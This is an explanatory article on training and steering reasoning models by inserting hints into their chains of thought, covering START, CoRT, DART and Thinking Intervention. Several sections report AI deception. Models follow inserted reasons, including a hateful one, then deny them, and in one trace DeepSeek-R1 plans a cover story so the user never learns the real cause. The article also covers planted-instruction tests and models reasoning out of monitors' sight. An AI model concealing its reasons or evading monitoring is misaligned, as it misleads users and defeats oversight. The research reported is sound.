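# Injecting hints into a reasoning model's chain of thought during training

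## Reasoning traces, inserted hints and what it means to preserve a model's reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before giving its final answer. Early examples include OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, both trained heavily with reinforcement learning. A reasoning trace is the text of one chain of thought, between the markers that open and close the thinking block. Because a trace is ordinary text, a developer can stop the model partway through, insert a sentence and let the model continue from there. The inserted sentence is called a hint, and the place where it goes is the insertion point.

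Since early 2025, researchers have used edited traces of this kind as training material. They usually want to teach a habit that the model lacks, such as running a few lines of code instead of doing long arithmetic, without paying people to write whole solutions. The method's value depends on how much human work the hints require and on whether the model keeps its native reasoning, meaning the reasoning ability and habits it had before this training. The second condition is hard to define because ability and habits can change separately, and researchers measure each in more than one way.

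### How a model continues from words it did not write

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a question $x$ and the tokens so far, $y_{<t}$, a model with weights $\theta$ computes a probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for every possible next token. Software samples one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The calculation doesn't record where the earlier tokens came from, so if an engineer inserts a sentence, the model computes the same next-token distribution as if it had sampled those tokens itself.

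Take an invented example, a question that asks for the sum of the digits of 2^60. Left alone, the model might write:

> 2^60 is 2^30 squared, and 2^30 is 1,073,741,824. Squaring that in parts gives 1,152,921,504,606,746,976. The digits add up to 81.

One digit of the product is wrong. Now stop the trace after the second sentence and insert a hint, here in bold:

> 2^60 is 2^30 squared, and 2^30 is 1,073,741,824. So I have to square that. **This is tedious by hand, so I can use Python.** `print(sum(int(d) for d in str(2**60)))` Output: 82. The digits add up to 82.

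The hint often ends with the characters that open a code block, so code is by far the most likely continuation. When the model closes the block, software runs the code and inserts the output into the trace. The finished trace therefore includes text the model didn't write, namely the hint and the code's output, and training has to deal with both.

A sentence inserted into a reasoning trace can strongly change the answer, though the effect varies by model. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 requests for lists, each with one item that appeared in nearly every answer, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence in the trace giving a mild reason to leave that item out. Over 100 samples per request, the item's frequency fell from 99.8% to 7.1% for Qwen3-235B and from 99.6%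 to 13.9% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek-R1 still named it 43.6% of the time. A model can therefore depart from an inserted thought, because the question and the weights still influence every later token. Lists of favourites are also easy to sway, because they have no correct answer that could conflict with the inserted reason.

### Hints in the prompt, hints in the trace, and misleading hints

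The same hint affects a model differently when it is placed in the user's message rather than in the reasoning trace. Hao and colleagues compared the two placements in a small case study, using a hint to leave out Abraham Lincoln. When the hint was in the user prompt, the model reasoned that the user wanted Lincoln excluded. The model treated the exclusion as its own decision, in the first person, only when the hint was in the trace. A prompt hint is an instruction that the model may follow, discuss or ignore, whereas a trace hint is already part of the reasoning. The terms used in the literature can be misleading. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRT*, a method for teaching models to run code while thinking, use "prompt-hint" for a kind of trace hint, a sentence placed directly after the marker that opens the thinking block.

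Other research uses "hint" to mean a misleading or illicit cue added to a question, such as a user's suggested answer. Researchers check whether the trace mentions the cue when the answer changes to match it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of cue. When a cue influenced an answer, the trace acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. An earlier evaluation that Young summarises found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These cues are meant to test honesty, not to help with the problem, but the results still matter for training on hinted traces. They show that a model's own account of what influenced it is poor evidence, so researchers have to compare behaviour with and without a hint to learn what it did.

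### Three ways to train on a hinted trace

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest. The developer collects finished traces and adjusts the weights to make each token of them more probable, given the tokens before it. The loss for one trace of $T$ tokens is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $m_t$ is a mask, 1 for a token that counts and 0 for a token that the loss skips. With every $m_t$ in the trace set to 1, the sum runs over the hint exactly as it runs over the model's own words, and the model learns to produce the hint. It learns the hint harder than the rest, in fact. The push on a token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives the token. A word that the model already expected with probability 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, and an inserted word with probability 0.001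 gets 0.999.

Setting $m_t = 0$ on the hint removes that push but leaves the hint in the context of everything after it. The model then learns to continue after a suggestion to use Python, but isn't directly trained to make the suggestion. Nobody inserts hints when the finished model is in use, so a developer who wants the behaviour to start unprompted has good reason to leave the hint unmasked. *START* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the first of the methods to train on a fixed library of hints, describes no mask on them. The trained model's traces contain library sentences verbatim, including "I can use Python to perform complex calculations for this problem", which would be unlikely if the loss had skipped those words.

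Training on interpreter output would teach the model to predict what a program prints, which could easily lead it to make up output. Li and colleagues mask execution results in the reinforcement-learning stage of CoRT, and report that this makes training much less likely to collapse.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning but changes where the text comes from. The developer samples many attempts per problem, discards those that fail a filter (usually for a wrong final answer, sometimes also for an unwanted habit) and fine-tunes on the rest. Hints can be inserted during sampling, so that the remaining traces show the new behaviour and also reach the right answer. The model writes most of such a trace itself, so the trace is closer to on-policy text (text sampled from the model being trained) than a solution by a human or another model would be. It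 is not fully on-policy, because the model did not write the hint and continued from a prefix it might never have reached alone.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains on fresh attempts, or rollouts, and weights each by its result. The aim is to maximise the expected reward, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

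The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better an attempt did than the others in its group. In GRPO, a common variant, it is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so every token of a successful attempt gets about +1.73 and every token of a failed one about −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Inserting hints during RL is meant to address a related problem, which is that tool calls can't be rewarded if no attempt makes one.

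Training on an unmasked hint in an RL rollout makes the hint more probable when the attempt goes well and less probable when it goes badly, which SFT cannot do. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) take this approach in DART, the method they present in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*. The tokens after a branching point, including the hint, share one advantage, and the mask described in the paper covers only the interpreter's output. This has a small theoretical flaw, because the gradient formula assumes that the model sampled every token being scored, and the model did not sample the hint.

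### Why tool use became the main test case

Nearly all of this work concerns tool-integrated reasoning, in which the model writes code, has it run and continues from the output. Tool use is easy to study because a program can count the calls and check the answers, and many reasoning models fail to use tools they are given. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, gave two Qwen3 thinking models a Python tool for BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems. The 4-billion-parameter model made 0.07 calls per attempt and the 30-billion model 0.00. Accuracy fell anyway, from 54.3% to 50.3% for the smaller model and from 66.0% to 58.0% for the larger. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the reasoning of thinking models is unusually fragile, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the models rarely call tools, since the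 ordinary instruct model in the same comparison lost more accuracy, dropping from 51.3% to 39.5%.

Asking a model more insistently to use tools while it reasons may not help. While building START, Li and colleagues tried a direct request, detailed instructions and worked demonstrations, but none of them got QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 or o1-mini to call code within a long chain of thought. Hints inserted in the trace produced Python code every time. In the DART experiments, a model trained by RL with a prompt asking for programs called tools only after it had finished thinking.

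Li and colleagues, the DART team, attribute models' failure to use tools while reasoning to post-training. They argue that developers teach long reasoning from text-only traces and then reward correct final answers, but teach tool use from separate data, so the model rarely combines the two. The START paper suggests instead that heavy training on problem-solving weakens the ability to follow instructions. Neither group isolates its explanation in an experiment, and the failure is not universal. The CoRT paper reports code use in 50% of 100 problems with prompting alone, and in 90% when a single sentence was added at the start of the trace. The CoRT prompt was long and specific, which may partly explain why the result differs from START's. In both studies, the models could write useful code before either team trained them, but lacked the inclination to do so while reasoning.

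### Four senses of "preserving native reasoning"

Papers in this area often claim to teach tool use while preserving the model's original reasoning. It is reasonable to worry that training could damage that reasoning. START lists among its limitations that hand-designed hints may disrupt the model's flow of thought, and fine-tuning on narrow data can cause forgetting. But "preserving the model's reasoning" can mean at least four different things, each of them measurable.

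**Accuracy with no tool or hint available.** The most direct test of ability is to compare the trained model with the original on the same problems, with no interpreter and no inserted hints. A score with tools can't replace this test. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on tool-using traces from a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. These were complete traces with no inserted hints. With the tool, accuracy on BeyondAIME rose from 50.3% to 53.5%, so an evaluation with the interpreter switched on would have shown only an improvement. Without the tool, accuracy fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of attempts reached the length limit. In one of those attempts, the model wrote Python that it had no way to run, made up the output, reasoned from it, and then repeated a nearly identical line more than 1,500 times until it ran out of tokens.

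**Pass@k** is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. If one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half of the problems and never the rest, both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With eight attempts, the first model reaches 0.996 while the second stays at 0.5. Training can therefore make a model more reliable on problems it can already solve sometimes, while the set of problems it can solve stays the same or shrinks.

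Something like the first case appears in the DART comparisons. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers up to 999, RL with a tool-use prompt raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 from 52.08% to 59.44% but its pass@8 only from 69.22% to 69.91%. For the 4-billion-parameter model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same recipe left pass@1 almost unchanged (65.98% to 65.15%) and cut pass@8 from 83.32% to 74.99%. On the same questions, the DART team's reproduction of START lowered pass@1 to 55.82% but left pass@8 nearly unchanged at 82.22%. Which of these two models kept its reasoning therefore depends on whether one judges by pass@1 or pass@8. The GPQA figures need some caution because the questions offer four options and blind guessing would score 90% at eight attempts, so a model can keep its pass@8 high by varying its answers to questions it often gets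 wrong.

**The probability of the training text under the original model.** Here the measurement comes before training and applies to the data. Write $\pi_0$ for the original model and compute the average surprise per token,

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A low value means that the original model might well have written the text itself, so training on it should change the model only slightly. The number is therefore useful as a warning, but it can't be used to prove that training left a model intact, and the average is particularly insensitive to hints. Suppose a trace of 5,000 tokens averages 0.30 per token, and a 12-token hint replaces some of them at 6.9 per token, a probability of one in a thousand. The average rises only to about 0.32. The trace still looks like the model's own writing by this measure, yet it contains twelve tokens that have a strong effect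 on the weights, in the same direction in every trace that uses the hint. Improbable text also isn't harmful in itself, since a model learns little from a hint it would have written anyway.

**Habits.** The last sense concerns how often the model checks a result, backtracks or tries another method, and how long its traces run. Researchers can measure these habits separately from correctness. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) counts them in 15,282 annotated responses from 15 open-weight models, chosen so that thinking models could be compared with instruct models of the same family. A model's habits can change while its score stays the same, and Li and colleagues deliberately produced such a change with CoRT. Some of their hints told the model not to doubt Python's arithmetic, because DeepSeek-R1 tended to redo the interpreter's calculations by hand. After fine-tuning on 30 annotated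 problems, a 32-billion-parameter model with access to Python averaged 77.8% over five mathematics benchmarks, against 77.5% for the original model without Python, and used about 30% fewer tokens. Most users would call this an improvement even though it fails to preserve the model's habits, provided that the lost checks were redundant and the model still catches mistakes in the logic of its code, which the CoRT hints were not meant to discourage.

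## Writing into a model's reasoning without training it, from early 2025

From early 2025, researchers tested the effects of inserted text by editing a model's reasoning traces as it ran, without changing its weights. Their results matter for training because fine-tuning on hinted traces teaches a model to reproduce whatever followed the hint. That may be the behaviour the developer wanted or several paragraphs of reasons to dismiss the hint.

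### Budget forcing: one word to prolong thinking

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. They then controlled the length of the new model's reasoning with a technique they call budget forcing. To shorten a trace from the model, s1-32B, software adds the marker that closes the thinking block. To lengthen one, software blocks that marker and appends the word "Wait". In their example, the model counts the r's in "raspberry", gets two and is about to stop. After "Wait", it rereads the question, spells out the word and gets three.

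Budget forcing met the length limit every time, while asking for a certain length in the prompt worked much less well. When the prompt set a token limit, s1-32B stayed within it in only two of five test settings, because it can't reliably count tokens. When the prompt limited the number of steps, the model wrote fewer but longer steps.

Extra thinking raised s1-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 only slightly, from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. Accuracy leveled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops. Muennighoff and colleagues also compared different words, blocking the marker twice in each case. With "Wait", the model solved one more AIME problem than with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no word at all, which could easily be chance. The larger test sets are more informative. With no word added, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.2%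 on MATH500 (500 competition problems) and from 57.6% to 55.1% on GPQA-Diamond. With "Wait", it stayed at 93.0% on MATH500 and rose to 59.6% on GPQA-Diamond, and "Hmm" did equally well on both. Forcing a model to continue is therefore not enough, because the added word can affect whether the extra text helps.

Later work found less benefit from adding "Wait". *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that s1's accuracy rose with the fourth "Wait" and dropped with the fifth. It attributed most or all of the apparent benefit of longer thinking to the method's other half, cutting traces short, which lowers the model's scores and so makes longer traces look better by comparison. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), researchers appended "Wait" to the traces of a Qwen3.5 model that had gone through RL with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The model used more tokens,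 but its accuracy did not start rising with length again.

### Thinking Intervention: inserting an instruction

"Wait" carries no information about the task. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), released in March of that year, tested sentences that do. In the basic version, a program watches the end of the trace for certain trigger strings. If $x$ is the question, $r_{<i}$ the trace so far, $S$ the set of triggers and $v$ the text to insert, then

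$$\text{intervene}(x, r_{<i}) = \begin{cases}[r_{<i},\, v] & \text{if } r_{<i} \text{ ends with a string in } S\\ \text{no change} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The text goes in before the model has written anything when the trigger is the opening marker of the thinking block, as it was in all the main experiments. Triggers such as "wait" or "Hmm" put the text at a moment of hesitation, and the closing marker puts it at the end of the block.

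The method needs little human work. For tests of instruction following, GPT-4o read each prompt and wrote a reminder of the prompt's strict requirements, such as a minimum length of 300 words. A short script then added "I should" to the front to make the reminder a first-person thought. For the other tests, the researchers wrote one sentence and used it for every question.

They compared four conditions: the plain prompt, a reminder added to the prompt, text inserted in the trace, and both together. IFEval, the test of instruction following, has about 500 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing an itinerary without commas. An answer counts only if it meets all of its prompt's requirements. The second test, SEP, puts a stray instruction in the material the model has to work on. In one case, the model is asked to interpret a statute, and the supplied text also asks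 what a book is primarily made of. Robustness is the share of 500 such cases in which the model doesn't answer the planted request. The table gives percentages for six open models, five of them smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | IFEval, plain | IFEval, prompt reminder | IFEval, trace | SEP, plain | SEP, prompt reminder | SEP, trace | SEP, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
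| R1-Qwen-7B | 55.1 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 62.6 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 70.4 | 72.8 | 75.4 | 34.0 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 70.4 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 34.8 | 46.2 | 50.2 | 66.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 22.2 | 36.2 | 31.4 | 43.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.6 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 44.8 | 48.0 | 53.8 | 57.0 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 79.9 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 34.2 | 50.4 | 52.8 | 65.8 |

Adding text to the trace gives better results than the plain prompt for every model on both tests. On IFEval, the prompt reminder has almost the same wording as the text in the trace, so comparing the two mainly shows the effect of placement. Averaged over the six models, the reminder adds 3.9 points in the prompt and 5.0 in the trace. Most of the gain therefore comes from repeating the requirement, and only about one point comes from putting it inside the reasoning. For R1-Llama-70B, the reminder worked better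 in the prompt.

On SEP, the average gain is 8.2 points for the prompt reminder, 10.0 for the trace and 18.2 for both, so the two effects add up. When there was no planted request, answer quality, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, changed by less than 1.5 points. The robustness scores need careful interpretation, since a weak model can score well by failing to carry out the planted request. The researchers say this is why R1-Qwen-7B has the best score with a plain prompt.

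For the safety tests, the inserted sentence was "I am a helpful, respectful and honest assistant." XSTest contains 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. With a plain prompt, the R1-Qwen models refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests. Inserting the sentence raised their refusal rate on these requests by about 40 points, and in the two larger models it reduced compliance with harmless requests by less than two points. The refusal rate of QwQ-32B, which was safer to begin with, rose by only about 10 points. On SORRY-Bench, which has 450 harmful requests in 45 categories, R1-Qwen-32B refused about 87% with both the inserted sentence and a standard safety prompt, nearly 20 points more than with the safety prompt alone.

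The inserted sentence contains no safety rules, so the models must already have been able to recognise most of these requests as harmful, just as the models in the tool-use studies could already write code. The results for STAR1-32B, a version of R1-Qwen-32B that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 1,000 safety examples, fit this reading. Inserting the sentence raised its refusals by only 3 to 5 points on XSTest and by less than 2 on SORRY-Bench, because training had already produced most of the refusals that the sentence could bring out.

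The researchers also varied the insertion itself, using R1-Qwen-32B:

- **Position.** With a safety reminder in the prompt, the model refused about 70% of harmful XSTest requests when the sentence came at the start of the trace, and about 50% when it came in the middle or at the end. The suggested reason is that a line of reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it runs.
- **Length.** A longer sentence that told the model to check whether the request was dangerous raised refusals by about 10 points, but lowered compliance with harmless requests by more than 10.
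- **Person.** Changing "I am" to "You are" made a difference of less than 3 points on XSTest. In one trace the model continued in the second person for a sentence and then went back to "I".
- **A second model as editor.** The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrite the trace to make it safer. In most comparisons this did no better than the fixed sentence, and it cost more. The editor was much smaller than the model it was correcting, so the result says little about stronger editors.

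The effect of position makes tool use harder to teach. A reminder about safety or format can go at the start, but a suggestion to run code often makes sense only once a calculation comes up, perhaps thousands of tokens into the trace.

### Does attention explain the effect?

The Thinking Intervention paper offers an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. For each token $i$, the model gives every earlier token $j$ a weight

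$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j' \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the model computes from the tokens. The weights for each $i$ add up to one, and a larger weight means that more information flows from $j$ to $i$. The researchers asked R1-Qwen-14B how people made Molotov cocktails. In one run they put "You are a safe assistant" in the prompt, and in the other they put "I am a safe assistant" in the trace. The first run produced instructions and the second a refusal. In the model's final layer, later reasoning tokens gave little weight to the sentence in the prompt and considerably more to the sentence in the trace. The proposed conclusion is that reasoning attends mostly to itself, so text in the prompt has little influence on it.

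This evidence is thin because it comes from one question, one model and one layer, and the two traces are not comparable. The run with the sentence in the prompt produced a long trace, whereas the refusal took only two more sentences. Attention weights add up to one, so even a model with no preference gives each token a larger share in a shorter text (1/60 among 60 tokens, 1/600 among 600). The inserted sentence was also much closer to the tokens that attended to it. A fair test would compare texts of equal length and distance, then block attention to the sentence to see if the refusal disappeared. The IFEval results also count against the explanation, since a reminder in the prompt achieved nearly four-fifths of the gain, which would be unlikely if the model barely attended to the prompt while reasoning.

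### Correct solutions that models argue with

It is harder to make a model accept a piece of reasoning than to change its behavior with a reminder or safety sentence. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025) tested this with the strongest possible hint, a full correct solution. The study used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 70 billion and 7 billion parameters, and DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by RL. Each model first worked through the AIME 2024 problems without hints. The researchers split its traces into separate thoughts wherever "Wait" or "Alternatively" appeared. They then cut the trace after each thought in turn, added "Alternatively," followed by the correct solution and answer, and let the model continue.

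After seeing the solution, all the models often went on for thousands of tokens, though a model that recognised it would finish almost at once. In some cases they ended with a wrong answer. On one especially hard problem, none of them settled confidently on the right answer after seeing it. In one trace, the model accepted the correct value, 315, but only after nearly 3,000 more tokens and with a remark about how much time was left. The researchers saw a model switch to consistently accepting the solution only twice. In the case they describe, this happened after the seventeenth thought, when the model had already tried several approaches of its own.

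Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues do not report how often the models rejected the solution overall. Their main measure is the number of tokens written after it, which doesn't separate rejecting the solution from checking it. A model trained to verify its work might reasonably spend 2,000 tokens on an argument that appeared abruptly. The word "Alternatively" may also have prompted doubt, because in these models' own traces it introduces another attempt, and many such attempts fail. The researchers acknowledge that their way of inserting solutions may not match how the models reason.

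*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) supports the basic finding with a different design, in which models continue from a stronger model's partial reasoning. In mathematics, many models did not benefit, and some rejected a correct answer already in the trace and turned to a wrong approach. Guidance worked better for programming, where most models improved by 20% to 50%. The researchers also inserted distracting text and found that it did the most damage at the start of the trace. They suggest that models normally begin by restating the question, and that without this restatement the later reasoning has nothing to anchor it to the question. Inserted text therefore seems to have the most influence at the start of a trace, whether it helps or harms.

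Models do accept some reasoning from elsewhere. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) swapped reasoning traces between two versions of a model from different stages of training. On ten problems, both versions answered correctly without any supplied reasoning, but one version's trace had ended in a wrong answer. Given that trace, the models reproduced the wrong answer all ten times. The trace was complete and came from a closely related model, whereas Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues inserted a textbook-style solution into the middle of an unfinished argument. This suggests that familiarity and completeness may matter more than correctness, though ten problems are too few to settle it.

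### Insertions that cut the thinking short

Sometimes a model hardly thinks after an insertion. In the Molotov example, the trace with "I am a safe assistant" consisted of that sentence, a refusal and an offer to help with other questions. This does no damage when the request is clearly harmful, but when a harmless request sounds dangerous, the model needs to think to tell the difference, and a trace that goes straight to refusal skips that step.

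The researchers also shortened traces on purpose. On 500 MATH problems, they opened the trace with a remark that the problem needed solving "without thinking too much". R1-Qwen-14B's traces shrank from 3,281 to 2,494 tokens on average, while its accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.6%. R1-Qwen-32B's traces shrank by 23%, and its accuracy fell by 0.8 points. QwQ-32B's traces shrank by only 4%, but a similar request in the prompt cut them by 12%. Putting the request in both the prompt and the trace shortened the R1 models' traces by almost 40%, with accuracy within 1.2 points of that with the plain prompt.

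Shorter traces are welcome in a finished product, but in training data the change could go unnoticed. A filter that checks only final answers would keep short traces nearly as often as long ones, and the model would learn the shorter style along with whatever the hint was supposed to teach.

### Followed, then denied

In the list experiment by Hao and colleagues, inserting a mild reason into the trace was enough to remove Einstein from most lists of great scientists. The researchers also tried a harsher reason, that the model must avoid Einstein because he was human and it hated humans. This worked at least as well as the mild reason on two of the three models, and nearly as well on the third. After each list, the researchers asked the model why the missing item wasn't there. They counted an answer as an admission only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as part of the model's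 own reasoning. A language model did the grading, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of 500 answers.

| Model | Item still named after the hateful reason | Admitted the hateful reason | Admitted the mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

DeepSeek-R1 complied more often with the hateful reason than with the mild one. The hateful version also used capital letters, "must" instead of "should" and a repeated command at the end, so the reason itself may not have been more persuasive.

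When models didn't admit the real cause, they often gave a different one, a typical answer being that the list favoured scientists whose main work came later in the century. Before giving this answer in one trace, DeepSeek-R1 stated the real cause, wrote that the user must never know, and planned a cover story. In another trace, it described the omission as a deliberate provocation and showed no sign of concealment. Reading the traces would have exposed the first case but probably not the second.

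Two factors probably made the models less likely to admit the reason. In the published conversations, a system prompt told the model that its thinking was private and that users couldn't see it without permission, so a model might have withheld the reason because it was following instructions. Safety training also discourages models from telling a user that they hate humans, which may explain much of the gap between the last two columns. Hao and colleagues link the made-up explanations to internal activity associated with sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, but the correlation they report, 0.56, is the highest among 50 list items rather than a typical value. The best-supported finding is that two of the three models usually failed to name the reason even when it was mild and harmless.

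### What this means for a developer who trains on such traces

A hint that the model ignores can still end up in the training data. Suppose the model uses a hint with probability $q$, and answers correctly with probability $a_u$ when it uses the hint and $a_n$ when it doesn't. If the developer keeps only correct traces, the share of them that ignore the hint is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,a_n}{q\,a_u + (1-q)\,a_n}$$

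With invented values of $q = 0.6$, $a_u = 0.7$ and $a_n = 0.5$, that comes to 32%. The model ignored the hint in 40% of its attempts before filtering, so the filter helps very little. If the hint is unmasked, nearly a third of the examples then train the model to write the hint and ignore it. The developer needs a second filter that checks whether the model followed the hint. This is easy for tool use, where a program can check that code ran after the hint. It is much harder for a hint such as "check this step", because the model can respond with a sentence that checks nothing. SPLICE, a method from October 2026, instead uses special decoding measures to make the model engage with the hint during generation.

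Hao and colleagues' models acted on an absurd reason about as often as on a sensible one, so a developer can't count on the model to reject a bad hint. In mathematics, checking the answer removes many of the resulting errors, but not traces that reach the right answer for a bad reason. A task like listing great scientists has no answer to check. In these cases, the quality of the training data depends almost entirely on whoever wrote the hints.

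Models often misreport what influenced them, so a developer has to record every hint and insertion point when creating the data. Neither the finished text nor the model's later explanation will reliably show which sentences were inserted. Conversations that continue after the hinted answer have the same problem, and if a developer trained on those too, the model would be learning from invented explanations of its own behaviour.

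Researchers also can't edit reasoning that a model never writes in its trace, and the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra could do this with problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, while earlier models were limited to problems that would take about 6 minutes.

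## A fixed library of hints: START, March 2025

Li and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, released START as a preprint in March 2025 and published a revised version that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The method has two parts. In Hint-infer, software inserts a hint while the model works, without changing its weights. In Hint-RFT, the team fine-tunes the model on hinted traces that succeeded, so that it learns to write the hints itself.

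### Six sentences and a debugging template

Li and colleagues wrote six types of hint for mathematics, based on common patterns in long reasoning traces and typical uses of Python in mathematical work. Every hint ends by opening a Python code block.

| Type | Typical wording |
|---|---|
| Complex calculation | "I can use Python to perform complex calculations for this problem" |
| Self-reflection | "I can use Python to check if my approach is correct" |
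| Logic check | "maybe Python can assist in ensuring our logical deductions are sound" |
| Alternative method | "I can use Python to explore an alternative method" |
| General | "maybe using python here is a good idea" |
| Deeper thinking | "I can think more deeply about this problem through python tools" |

Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose language model, then wrote other phrasings of each type of hint. Hints led to Python code every time, while a detailed prompt about tool use did so in 3.3% of cases with QwQ-32B-Preview and 2.4% with R1-Qwen-32B.

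Programming problems needed a much longer hint. The inserted text states a plan to test the solution on the sample inputs, gives a skeleton program with places for those inputs and for print statements, and repeats the problem's test cases. It comes just before the model writes its final program, and problems with and without starter code have separate templates. In one example, the model's first program printed 2 and 6 instead of the 4 and 126 given in the problem statement. The model found an error in its running totals, rewrote the program and got both numbers right.

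### From hints to 40,000 traces

In mathematics, software inserts a hint either at random after "Wait" or "Alternatively", or just before the marker that closes the thinking block, when the model has finished its argument. The two words are frequent in QwQ-32B-Preview's traces and often mark a doubt or a new approach. A diagram in the preprint labels the hints "context-aware", but Li and colleagues describe no step that checks whether a hint suits the reasoning around it.

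To select training data, the team had QwQ-32B-Preview attempt every training problem without a hint, always taking the most probable next token, and then with a hint. They kept a trace only if the model had failed without the hint and succeeded with it, and they discarded traces with repetitive text. This left a seed set of 10,000 mathematical traces and, in the preprint, 2,000 programming traces.

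Fine-tuning QwQ-32B-Preview on the seed set produced an intermediate model, START-0, which uses Python unprompted. START-0 then attempted each training problem 16 times. The team kept at most one good trace per problem, which left 40,000 traces in mathematics and 10,000 in programming. They fine-tuned the original QwQ-32B-Preview on these traces to get START. START-0 therefore wrote most of the hints in the final training set itself, without software inserting them. The hints are still off-policy for QwQ-32B-Preview, which would rarely have written them.

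The second round no longer required the plain attempt to have failed. The team reports a pool of about 40,000 mathematics problems, so 40,000 traces, at one per problem, imply that START-0 solved nearly every problem it tried. But the published sources total only 36,895 problems, so at least one of these figures is imprecise.

START required little human work, but the exact amount is hard to measure. People wrote the six types of hint and the programming templates. The preprint says they also edited START-0's traces by hand where the content was unreasonable, but it doesn't give the number of edits. The text of the EMNLP paper no longer mentions editing by hand.

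### Results for two base models

The preprint covers only QwQ-32B-Preview and reports scores from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. The EMNLP version adds R1-Qwen-32B and averages the AIME and AMC scores over 16 samples per problem. This slightly lowered the scores of the QwQ version of START, from 66.7% to 64.8% on AIME 2024 and from 95.0% to 94.0% on AMC23, an easier competition. The main text of the EMNLP version gives a sampling temperature of 0.6, but an appendix still describes greedy decoding. The table shows the EMNLP results in percent.

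| Test | QwQ-32B-Preview | START from QwQ | R1-Qwen-32B | START from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 64.8 | 72.3 | 75.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 47.1 | 54.2 | 63.3 |
| AMC23 | 80.0 | 94.0 | 88.9 | 95.0 |
| MATH500 | 90.6 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 95.1 |
| GPQA | 58.1 | 63.6 | 61.6 | 64.6 |
| Average | 63.7 | 72.8 | 74.3 | 78.7 |

The average gain is about nine points for QwQ-32B-Preview and half that for the stronger R1-Qwen-32B. (The published average for the first START model is 72.3, but its five scores give 72.8.)

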